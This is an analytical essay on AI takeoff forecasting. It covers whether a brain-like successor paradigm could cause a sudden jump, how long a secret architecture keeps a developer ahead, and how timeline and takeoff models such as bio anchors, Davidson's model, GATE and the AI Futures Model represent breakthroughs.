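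Greenblatt thinks people would find a use for the weaker versions, for two reasons. First, developers could combine them with language models, so the new methods would become part of the existing trend and perhaps speed it up. Second, almost any learning method can make some use of human examples. People could train an early brain-like AI on 10^26 operations' worth of the best human data, far more than any person could take in, and get useful results from an algorithm that was still poor.

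Byrnes thinks imitation would do more harm than good. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she can ask him what he means. A module in her brain that made her repeat his words whenever the same situation came up would get in the way of understanding them. Greenblatt replied that people plainly learn by predicting and copying others, and that developers only need to find some way to use the data, which might differ from how the brain does it.

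Greenblatt has the stronger argument, because developers would try many combinations and only one has to work. Transformers have also absorbed parts of rival designs, which supports him. But those rivals still learned mostly by predicting text, and a paradigm that learns differently might be harder to combine.

### From the first results to superintelligence

Thirty person-years is the work of 15 researchers over two years. *AI 2027* estimates that crossing the same gap will take millions of person-years. In the extreme case, Byrnes thinks an AI could cross the whole gap in a single training run, becoming impressive and then superintelligent within the same week.

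He compares the new paradigm to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Such a program starts with no human knowledge, so getting it to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human then takes very little more. A brain-like AI would have to work its way up in the same way. Anything that could stop it from reaching superintelligence, such as an inability to use language well, would also stop it from becoming useful. So its developers would already have solved those problems by the time it was useful.

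Once the successor reached human level, its developers would have many easy ways to improve it. They could give it more neurons, run it faster, make copies that share what they learn, or make it more curious than people are.

Greenblatt points out that computers took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and that Go programs trained partly on human games were already quite strong before AlphaZero. Byrnes accepts this and compares language models to those older Go programs. But Greenblatt notes that the comparison suggests language models will do a large share of human work before the new paradigm arrives. It also suggests that the new paradigm will then need a year or two to beat the best people, and vastly more compute than a small group with a few chips would have.

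He also estimates how much compute AlphaZero needed to pass through the human range. He measures skill in standard deviations among players, placing a skilled player 2 above the median and a strongly superhuman one 7.5 above it. AlphaZero gained about 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, so he thinks crossing that range would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI that matches top humans more generally, he expects a gain of only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same gain in skill would take about 38,000 times as much compute.

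| Skill gained per tenfold increase in compute | Extra compute needed | Time at 12× a year | Chips needed, starting from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, faster estimate | 30× | 1.4 years | 300 |
| AlphaZero, slower estimate | 300× | 2.3 years | 3,000 |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000× | 4.2 years | 380,000 |

The last two columns show how much the speed of takeoff depends on Byrnes's estimate of compute. If the first human-level version fills the largest cluster, its developers have to wait for more chips and better software, which takes between one and four years. If it runs on ten chips, a large developer could provide 3,000 almost at once, and the richest might be able to provide 380,000. Greenblatt's slower rate of improvement therefore doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff unless he is also right that the first version will need a lot of compute.

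### The challenge to name a bottleneck

Christiano's supporters could reply that speed, size and copying are all available before AI reaches human level. Developers would use them early to make up for other weaknesses, so these advantages wouldn't cause a sudden leap later. Byrnes answers that some obstacle must then be holding progress back, and he challenges his critics to name it. The obstacle would have to be slow to fix, and it would have to let the new AI do impressive things that put it clearly on the path to human-level intelligence but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that meets these conditions.

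Greenblatt's candidate is compute efficiency. An algorithm that uses 1,000 times as much compute as the brain could still be impressive, and improving it would take time. This meets Byrnes's conditions if developers are willing to spend heavily on an inefficient algorithm.

Another commenter suggests that the brain might depend on some 20 separate innovations, each of which makes it somewhat more intelligent. Evolution works by small changes that must be immediately useful, so each innovation must have helped even before the others existed. Researchers who had found only some of them might have an AI like an unskilled worker, or one that was very capable but extremely expensive, and finding the rest would be the bottleneck.

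The evolutionary argument makes it likely that useful intermediate stages exist, but an improvement that helps a rat survive may not lead to a product that anyone would choose over a language model. According to a further comment, researchers may also find the pieces in a different order from evolution. Someone copying a modern steam engine part by part could have a machine that does nothing until the last part is in place, even though engineers developed the original from simpler working engines.

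Suppose there are 20 innovations and each takes ten person-years to find. If the AI first surpasses language models at some task after the 17th innovation, 30 person-years of work remain, as Byrnes predicts. If it does so after the tenth, 100 remain, which a team of 50 could finish in two years if the work divides well. A slow takeoff requires each innovation to be much harder to find than this. If each took 1,000 person-years, even the last three would take 300 researchers a decade.

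Byrnes thinks the remaining pieces would be easy to find. Neuroscientists have published about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, and he expects these to become much more useful once someone understands the overall design. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely, particularly before AI can automate research.

In July 2026, Byrnes added a note answering the objection that improvements in language models supposedly accumulated over many years. He cites *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where he argues that this history is misleading and that much of the real progress came from better data. A brain-like AI would not depend on large collections of human text, so its developers could skip the work of improving that data. It would also need so little compute to train that they could test ideas much faster than developers of language models can, though this again assumes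 that his compute estimate is right.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI. He says he would probably raise this slightly out of respect for people who disagree with him.

He takes smaller jumps much more seriously. He gives perhaps a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a new paradigm or a large algorithmic advance will bring at least two years of AI progress at once. He gives about a 20% chance that this will happen at some point before AI becomes vastly superhuman. He equates two years of progress with roughly a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which would take about 2.4 years at a growth rate of 12× a year. He also thinks people working on AI safety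 tend to underrate the possibility of such a jump.

Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree less about the length of takeoff than one might expect from the 3%. Greenblatt expects it to last between six months and a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance of a decade. Byrnes expects zero to two years. They differ more about the conditions in which it would begin. Greenblatt describes takeoff happening at a leading developer with a huge cluster, after AI has already changed the economy. Byrnes expects a small group to do it in a world much like today's, probably before the new AI has any customers.

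### When a successor might arrive

In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how soon a new paradigm might appear. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so his middle estimate for an equally important successor is another nine years. He gives a 25% chance that it will come within three years.

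The 25% follows from assuming that we are looking at the transformer's reign at a random moment. There is then a 25% chance that we are in its last quarter. If so, the nine years so far make up at least three quarters of the total, which leaves at most three. For a development that is a years old, the same reasoning gives the chance of an equally important successor within t years:

P = t/(a + t)

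The table applies the formula to four of the developments that Alexander lists.

| Development | Age in 2026 | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | about 70 years | 4% | 13% | 26% |
| Modern deep learning | 16 years | 16% | 38% | 61% |
| Transformer | 9 years | 25% | 53% | 74% |
| Reasoning models | 2 years | 60% | 83% | 93% |

How soon a successor is likely to arrive depends mostly on which earlier development it has to equal. Another advance as important as reasoning models is likely within three years, but a replacement for neural networks is not. Alexander thinks that human-level AI will almost certainly use neural networks and will probably use deep learning, so the middle two rows are the most relevant. Based on the transformer's row, the successor has a 36% chance of arriving within five years, whereas Byrnes doubted in 2025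 that his paradigm would come that soon.

Lindy's law uses only age. Alexander considers whether the easiest discoveries have already been made, but thinks the growing number of researchers, and eventually help from AI, will more than compensate. The formula also doesn't estimate how large an advance the successor would bring, so the 25% chance of a successor within three years can't be read as the chance of a jump.

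### Where a new paradigm would start

Alexander himself doesn't expect a jump. He thinks developers will stay with language models for as long as scaling works. If it stops working, they will spend a few months trying ideas they already have, and one of these will let progress continue from the same point at the same rate. The best forecast would then be to extend the current trend, even if language models never reach human level.

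Past changes only partly fit this. LSTMs were still setting records when the transformer appeared, and developers were still scaling up pretraining when reasoning models arrived. Progress on some benchmarks then continued without a visible jump, as Alexander would expect. On others, both changes put models ahead of the earlier trend, and reasoning models also sped up later progress.

His prediction also depends on the new paradigm needing about as much compute as the old one. If Byrnes is right about compute, and an AI trained with 2×10^22 operations matches the best language model, a developer with a cluster built for runs of 10^26 operations could immediately train the new AI with 5,000 times as much. At the usual growth of 4.1× a year, that increase would take six years. The new paradigm might start level with the best language models, but it would soon surpass them.

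Other well-known critics of language models predict a change of method but don't commit to a sudden jump in capability. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first human-level AI may still use deep learning but won't be a language model. LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Ilya Sutskever's complaint that AI has more companies than ideas is also a call for new research, not a prediction of how suddenly that research would produce results.

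If these critics are right that language models will fall short, progress could just as well slow for years while researchers look for a better replacement. A jump follows only if the replacement also needs little compute, or little further work once it begins to succeed. Byrnes has the least direct evidence for these two premises, because nobody has yet built the kind of AI he describes.

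## Whether a secret architecture could give one developer a lasting lead

A jump in capability becomes a lead if only one developer has the architecture behind it. The size of the lead is the compute-equivalent gain converted into months of progress. The lead lasts until rivals learn of the idea, find it themselves, or make up the difference with more compute.

### A tenfold gain with two times to imitation

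Suppose one of several equally advanced developers releases a model with a new architecture that gives a 10× gain in effective compute. If effective compute grows 12× a year, that developer is 11 months ahead. The table shows each developer's progress, in months, beyond the level they all shared before the release. Rivals have their own models with the new architecture after six months in one case and after two years in the other.

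| Months since release | Leader | Rivals, imitation after 6 months | Rivals, imitation after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 17 | 17 | 6 |
| 11 | 22 | 22 | 11 |
| 24 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Rivals who need two years to copy the design stay 11 months behind until they do. Ordinary progress still takes them to the level of the leader's first release after 11 months, so keeping the secret beyond that point doesn't make any particular ability exclusive for longer. The leader benefits because it keeps gaining new abilities 11 months before its rivals.

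This assumes that the old architecture can eventually reach the same abilities. If Byrnes is right that language models can't match his brain-like AI, only the leader would have the new abilities until the secret got out.

Buying more compute is a slow way to catch up with a developer whose secret architecture makes its compute ten times as effective. If both developers start with the same amount of compute, and the leader's grows 4.1× a year while the rival's grows 8.2×, the rival needs 3.3 years to close the gap. A rival that starts with ten times the leader's compute can already offset the advantage.

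### How an idea reaches rivals

Google gave rivals the transformer by publishing it. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group, points out that papers from academic laboratories had already used attention, so rivals might have found the transformer soon anyway. Newer designs, such as Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, have also spread through publication.

DeepSeek publishes its main designs as a matter of strategy. According to ChinaTalk, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has emphasised the company's culture of openness in interviews. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the main features of the V3 model, including its mixture of experts, compressed attention and training to predict several tokens at once. But a developer that wanted a lasting lead wouldn't publish, so the other ways a design can reach competitors matter more.

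Researchers who change jobs can take knowledge of a secret architecture with them. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen, describes a 500-person laboratory facing "constant recruiting raids". If 50 people know a design and each has a 10% chance of leaving within a year, the chance that they all stay is 0.5%. If five people know it, the chance is 59%. Five people may be enough to invent an architecture, but training a frontier model with it takes many more. Departing staff may still keep the secret, and frequent moves don't show how often they reveal one.

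Suppliers can also learn what a developer is working on. After Meta's deal with Scale AI, a company that produces training data, several AI developers mostly stopped using Scale. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, these developers didn't want Meta to see which data they needed most.

An architecture is easier to steal than a trained model, because a description of the design might fit in a few pages, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. The thief would still need the compute and skill to train a model. It is hard to know how often such theft happens, since both the thief and the victim may have reasons to keep quiet.

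Rivals can infer some things about an architecture from how a product behaves. If a new architecture made long documents much cheaper to process, rivals could probably tell from the product's price and speed. If it only reduced training compute, they might see no sign of it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring cycle in which one developer jumps ahead and others reverse-engineer its methods. However, the catch-up times it reports would look much the same if rivals had found the methods independently.

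Even a rival that can't work out the design learns from the product that something better exists. If five developers each have a 1% chance per year of finding an idea, it takes almost 14 years to reach an even chance that at least one succeeds. If seeing the product raises each developer's chance to 20% per year, it takes about seven and a half months.

OpenAI gave its rivals a strong hint about how its first reasoning model, o1-preview, worked when it released the model in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and that its accuracy kept improving with more training and more time to think. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. Cloutier and colleagues mention two earlier hints, an OpenAI paper on rewarding individual reasoning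 steps and the company's hiring of researcher Noam Brown. By mid-2024, they write, every major laboratory was publishing research on using more compute to answer each question.

### From o1 to R1

DeepSeek (2024) announced a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after the release of o1-preview, and claimed that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks. The full model, R1, followed in January 2025, about four months after o1-preview.

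The method turned out to be simple. Guo and colleagues started with V3, which DeepSeek had pretrained. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked whether they were correct and in the right format. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. With this method alone, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students. R1, which had some further training, scored 79.8%, compared with the 74.4% OpenAI had reported for o1.

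The extra training also cost little. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI made the same accusation. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, instead credited DeepSeek's own ideas and the published work it had built on, as Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reports.

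DeepSeek told the reviewers of its paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but its researchers acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with many answers from those models. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, told Scientific American he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested the method was good enough without copying. OpenAI's outputs may have helped, but they probably weren't essential.

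Four months is a low estimate of how long DeepSeek took to catch up. On the broader set of benchmarks used by Cloutier and colleagues, R1 was still 12 points behind when it came out. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

Copying an architecture would probably take longer, because a rival would usually have to pretrain a new model, whereas DeepSeek could start from V3. Even if the rival learned the full design on the day of release, copying it within six months would be fast.

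### How far open models trail

Comparisons between closed models and open ones, whose parameters anyone can download, give broader evidence of how long imitation takes. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. More recent gaps are shorter. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months.

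In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient because an open model can count as having caught up even if its score is somewhat lower. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate of how long open models take to reach the same measured level.

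The true lag could be even longer, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their best models. An architecture that a company used only internally would not affect the index.

The lag is similar for hacking and other cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists it as six to seven months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in its own tests, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

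It isn't clear whether open models are catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the catch-up time has halved with each of three generations of AI, but that is a very short trend. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is slightly longer than the three-month average it found for 2023 to 2025. The two estimates measure different things, since Cloutier and colleagues time how long open models take to match the first leading model of each generation, while Epoch AI averages the lag over every day.

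None of these figures directly measures how long an architectural secret lasts. A rival can match a model's scores with better data or more compute without learning how the model works. Most leading models use some form of the published transformer, so there is no clear case on record of one developer keeping a large architectural gain to itself.

### Patel's argument about distillation

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that rival developers catch up within months because most progress comes from data, which they can extract by querying a public model and training on its answers. They can't copy training tricks or "architectural micro-optimizations" this way, so he reasons that catching up would be harder than it has been if those drove most progress.

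The podcast's small-scale experiments support his view that data matters more. But they used public text collections, so they don't show how much rivals gain from distillation.

Fast catch-up is also weaker evidence for Patel's explanation than he suggests. Rivals may catch up on architecture because so many designs are public, often published by the same Chinese companies that release open models. R1 suggests that rivals may also be able to work out a method themselves once they know roughly what to look for.

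Patel is probably right that a hidden architecture would stay secret longer than a data advantage, because a model's answers reveal little about its internal design. Distillation could still shrink the lead. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with only 3% of BERT's training compute. That is roughly 33 times less compute, more than enough to offset a 10× architectural gain. However, DistilBERT's developers had full access to BERT, whereas a rival using a public interface sees only what the owner chooses to show.

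Distillation is also mainly a way to catch up. Epoch AI says developers with little compute can improve algorithms and data faster than their rivals, copy rivals' innovations, or train on data from rivals' models. It thinks only the first option gives them a chance to take the lead. A developer that kept its best model private would prevent rivals from training on the model's answers, but it would also give up the revenue from selling access.

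### A small laboratory and a large one

The same idea is worth more to a developer with a lot of compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8×10^24 operations, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 11 times as many, and xAI trained Grok 4 with about 86 times as many. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. If Moonshot had found an architecture with a 10× gain and everything else was equal, its effective compute would have been slightly less than OpenAI's and about a ninth of xAI's.

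Everything else is rarely equal, though. Kimi K2.5 came out only about six months after Grok 4 and scored about the same on Epoch AI's index (148.2 against 147.4, well within the margin of error). This shows that a large advantage in compute doesn't guarantee a long lead in capability.

If the gain grows with scale, a large developer has more compute and also gets a larger gain from the same architecture. With the scaling curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and early-style transformers, a developer with 100 times the compute gets about 4.5 times the gain. A small laboratory might be unable to show that its idea works at full scale. It could raise money, form a partnership or sell itself to a larger company, but each would probably mean telling more people about the idea. If a large developer then copied the design, the small laboratory would lose its lead and still have less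 compute.

A design that needed very little compute would remove large developers' advantage, at least at first. If ten chips were enough, as Byrnes expects, a small laboratory could build the finished system without outside help, but so could hundreds of others once they knew how. The first laboratory's lead would therefore depend almost entirely on secrecy. If extra compute continued to improve the design, large developers would regain their advantage as soon as they learned the idea.

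### Whether AI research could extend the lead

A short lead could last longer if the leader used its better AI to make further discoveries before rivals caught up. Suppose rivals copy the architecture after six months, and until then the leader's AI doubles the speed of its software progress, from 3× to 9× a year, while everyone's compute grows at the usual rate. The leader gains an extra factor of 1.7, equal to less than three months of progress at 12× a year. If its AI instead makes software progress ten times as fast, the extra factor is about 140, and rivals would still be two years behind after copying the original architecture.

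For this to happen, 11 months of progress would have to make AI enormously better at research. That could be true if the leader's AI could run most research by itself and its rivals' AI could not. If both could already do that, or neither could, the difference would be smaller.

The leader's research would also have to speed up without a matching increase in compute. Epoch AI warns that this may be hard if the largest software gains appear only as training budgets grow. The leader would have to keep its later discoveries secret too, although fewer people might need to know about them if AI did most of the research.

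The leader could start using a new architecture before rivals have seen it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. If a developer used a new architecture internally for that long and kept its lead for six months after release, it would have about 13 months to do research with an AI that nobody else had.

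## How timeline and takeoff models treat a breakthrough

Researchers use timeline models to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, and takeoff models to estimate how fast it will improve from there. Most of these models represent software progress as a single quantity that grows smoothly, so they don't represent a new architecture separately. Forecasters who expect one have to add it themselves, and some obvious ways to do this give wrong answers.

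### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI would have at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that her framework treats compute as a key bottleneck and starts from the amount needed to train such an AI with 2020 methods. Cotra estimated this amount, R, mainly by comparison with the human brain. She then reduced it each year for better algorithms and looked for the date when a developer could afford what was left. If better algorithms halve the requirement every h years, the requirement in year t is:

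R(t) = R · 2^(−(t − 2020)/h)

She set h at two to three years, and her median date was 2050.

The formula assumes smooth progress, but Cotra did consider breakthroughs. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she separates steady improvement from "breakthrough" progress, which would take training a transformative model from practically impossible to broadly feasible. She also assigned a 10% probability to all her estimates of R being far too low. An architecture that made training 100 times more efficient would fall between her two categories, because it would be too sudden for the formula but wouldn't make a practically impossible training run feasible.

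According to Astral Codex Ten, she expected algorithms to improve at a steady 30% a year, but they improved by 200% a year. Over five years, the first rate compounds to a factor of 3.7 and the second to a factor of 243. Her forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about 65, which is as large an error as missing a major breakthrough. Epoch AI notes that she had deliberately lowered her estimate because researchers can improve benchmark scores without making equal progress on real tasks.

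### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

Tom Davidson built on Cotra's framework in a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them. Its length is roughly the gap in effective compute between the two, divided by the average rate at which effective compute grows. For example, if the gap is four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) and effective compute grows 12× a year, takeoff lasts 3.7 years.

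Davidson assumes that developers will reach AGI, or AI that can do almost everything people can, by improving and scaling up existing approaches rather than through a new paradigm. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes capabilities as increasing continuously with training compute and work on algorithms. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes the mathematical core as three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. These functions are smooth, so small changes in the inputs never cause a leap in the output.

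Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, has a similar equation for software. S is software efficiency, or how many "effective" operations one real operation is worth, and I is spending on software research:

growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace, and λ sets how much extra spending helps. If φ is positive, improvements get harder to find as software gets better. Another factor slows growth as S approaches a ceiling. When software is halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, it grows half as fast as it otherwise would.

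*GATE* then converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. Above a starting threshold, this share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A 100× gain automates a quarter of the tasks that people still did at the threshold if the line spans eight orders of magnitude, and half of them if it spans four.

A sudden gain would take time to reach the largest training run. In *GATE*, better software makes every existing chip more productive immediately, but the size of the largest run is the total effective compute spent on it so far. A 100× gain therefore makes that total grow faster. If the total had been growing 12× a year, and developers kept using the same share of their chips for training, it would be 100 times larger after just over three months.

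Epoch AI acknowledges that its model's single measure of effective compute doesn't distinguish improvements that let AI do existing tasks with less compute from those that make new tasks possible. A new architecture might make new tasks possible while saving little compute. Epoch AI considered it infeasible to model the two effects separately because the relationship between them is so poorly understood. As a result, AI could reach important levels of automation earlier or later than it does in the model.

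*GATE* has an optional setting for uncertainty, but it covers only the possibility that AI progress stalls. The possible futures are identical up to some point, after which progress in all but one of them levels off before AI can do every task. Investors in the model gradually learn whether AI will hit a limit, but they never see a sudden jump in capability.

### Why a jump doesn't fit the smooth equation

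Multiplying S by 100 on the day someone discovers a new architecture is the simplest way to add it to *GATE*, but this wrongly slows later progress because the equation treats every rise in S as using up easy ideas. Suppose φ is 0.83, λ is 1, and research spending doubles every year, which makes software improve 2.3× a year. After the jump, the growth rate drops to 1/46 of what it was, because 100^0.83 is about 46. Five years later, software is only about three times better than it would have been without the discovery.

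That would make sense if the architecture had brought forward improvements that researchers were about to find anyway. But a new design usually has many improvements of its own still to find, and in the historical cases that Grace collected, sharp changes in the rate of progress usually coincided with jumps. It is better to give architecture a separate factor, A:

effective compute = A × S × physical compute

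A can then jump while S continues as before. If the new architecture also makes later research easier, the modeller can raise θ or the ceiling.

### The returns parameter

Much of the debate about takeoff concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more hardware. Whether this happens depends on r, the returns to software research. Epoch AI defines r so that doubling the total research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. In *GATE*'s notation, r is λ/φ.

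Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it does each month is proportional to software efficiency, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one, but the AI works twice as fast. The time each doubling takes is therefore multiplied by:

b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, b is below 1, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, and progress slows. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

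| r | b | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.59 | 38 months | 93 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.8 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.5 months | 17 months |

At r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 20 months. In practice, some limit would have to stop this, such as a ceiling on software efficiency or a shortage of chips for experiments.

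Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, using the number of researchers to approximate effort. It finds that r is probably above 1, meaning that software improves faster than effort grows. For example, if software efficiency triples each year while research effort doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

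This method attributes all of the progress to research effort. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found, part of that progress came from bigger training budgets. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute were held constant. That would halve r, which he thinks could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion. In the table, halving r from 1.2 to 0.6 increases the time for five doublings from two years to almost eight.

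Epoch AI points out an error in the other direction. Earlier estimates of r were based on software improving 3× a year, whereas Epoch AI's best guess is 10×. On a logarithmic scale, that change roughly doubles r, so the two corrections almost cancel. Epoch AI's essay leans towards the view that compute bottlenecks are strong, but still gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year once AI automates research.

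A new architecture could set off a burst of progress even if r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.6, AI does all the research, and a 100× gain lets it do 100 times as much research on the same chips. The next doubling of S then takes about two days instead of six months, and each later doubling takes 1.59 times as long as the one before. After ten doublings, which take about ten months in total, S has improved a further thousandfold and the pace is back to one doubling every six months. This estimate is an upper limit, because experiments take time and compute however many AI researchers there are.

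Davidson suggests another reason the burst would be smaller, which he calls a "paradigm tax". AI systems understand the transformer well because they learned from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote about it. No such material would exist for an architecture that AI had just invented, so AI systems might be worse than people at improving it. Developers could make up for this by having AI write examples or improving how it learns, but both would take time. Davidson would be surprised if data bottlenecks of all kinds more than doubled the length of an explosion.

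### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) relies on a trend in measured performance instead of a comparison with the brain. It uses effective compute to extrapolate METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete to the point where AI can replace all of a developer's programmers. It then models how AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments ("research taste") until it reaches superintelligence.

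The developers run the model many times with different parameter values, which gives a wide range of dates, but progress within each run follows smooth equations. In the median case, b is about 1.2, so improvements in research taste alone can't sustain an explosion. In 38% of runs, b is below 1.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, asks whether they should instead model new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend changes slope. He also points out that even if the change is sudden, the probability that it has happened by a given date rises fairly smoothly, because nobody knows when it will come. A smooth forecast can therefore be an average over many possible dates for a sudden change. That is good enough for estimating the chance of AGI by 2035, but it doesn't show how little warning there might be.

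Kokotajlo thinks takeoff could be extremely fast if it comes late. By then, developers would have built up vast amounts of compute, and the first methods to succeed would probably use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement. In his model, however, runs with earlier dates tend to have faster takeoffs.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model that doesn't include research taste as a separate skill. According to the paper, takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman research taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient. A very large architectural discovery by an AI system is one way this could happen.

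### Adding a breakthrough as a random event

Suppose AI will reach some target once effective compute has grown by another six orders of magnitude. At 12× a year, this takes 5.6 years. Now add a new architecture with a 100× gain, and suppose that in any year before its discovery there is a hazard, or rate of discovery, of 1/9. This is roughly what Alexander's rule of thumb suggests for a successor to the nine-year-old transformer. The chance that someone finds it within t years is:

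P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/9)

The gain covers two of the six orders of magnitude, and ordinary growth covers the other four in 3.7 years. If the discovery comes before then (a 34% chance), AI reaches the target at 3.7 years. If it comes between 3.7 and 5.6 years (a 12% chance), AI reaches the target on the day of the discovery. In the remaining 54% of cases, AI reaches the target at 5.6 years without the discovery.

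| Gain | Earliest arrival | Chance of earliest arrival | Chance of arrival in between | Chance of 5.6 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.6 years | 40% | 6% | 54% | 5.2 years |
| 100× | 3.7 years | 34% | 12% | 54% | 4.8 years |
| 10,000× | 1.9 years | 19% | 27% | 54% | 4.3 years |

Breakthroughs affect the early dates but leave the median at 5.6 years in every row, so a forecaster who publishes only a median would give the same answer with or without them. The size of the gain also matters less to the average than one might expect, because even a huge gain doesn't help until someone discovers it.

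The example leaves out the time it takes to bring a design to full scale. If scaling up takes a year, the chance of arrival at 3.7 years falls from 34% to 26%, and the chance of arrival at 5.6 years rises to 60%. The example also allows only one breakthrough, although at the same hazard rate the chance of two or more within 5.6 years is about 13%.

A new architecture might also change the rate of progress. A one-time 100× gain saves 1.9 years however far away the target is, provided it comes early enough, whereas a faster rate saves more time when the target is further away. Suppose that after two years, a discovery makes effective compute grow a third faster on a logarithmic scale, which is about the effect the fitted curves imply for the transformer. This saves 11 months if the target was originally six orders of magnitude away and 2.3 years if it was twelve. Forecasters should therefore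 use separate parameters for the two effects, especially when forecasting more than a few years ahead.

### Counting the transformer twice

The 12× growth rate includes 3× a year from software, and researchers estimated the 3× from a period in which the transformer arrived. Anyone who extends the trend therefore already assumes a similar breakthrough about once a decade. Anyone who also adds a 1/9 yearly chance of a breakthrough is assuming two per decade.

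To avoid this, a forecaster has to remove the transformer's contribution from the trend before adding a successor. Ho and colleagues attribute about a fifth of algorithmic progress to the transformer, on a logarithmic scale, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% to it. Removing a fifth lowers software progress from 3× a year to 2.4×, and removing 72% lowers it to 1.36×. The table applies these lower rates to the same target and keeps compute growth at 4× a year.

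| Transformer's share removed | Growth a year | Arrival without a successor | Average arrival with a possible 100× successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12× | 5.6 years | 4.8 years |
| One fifth | 9.6× | 6.1 years | 5.2 years |
| 72% | 5.4× | 8.2 years | 6.7 years |

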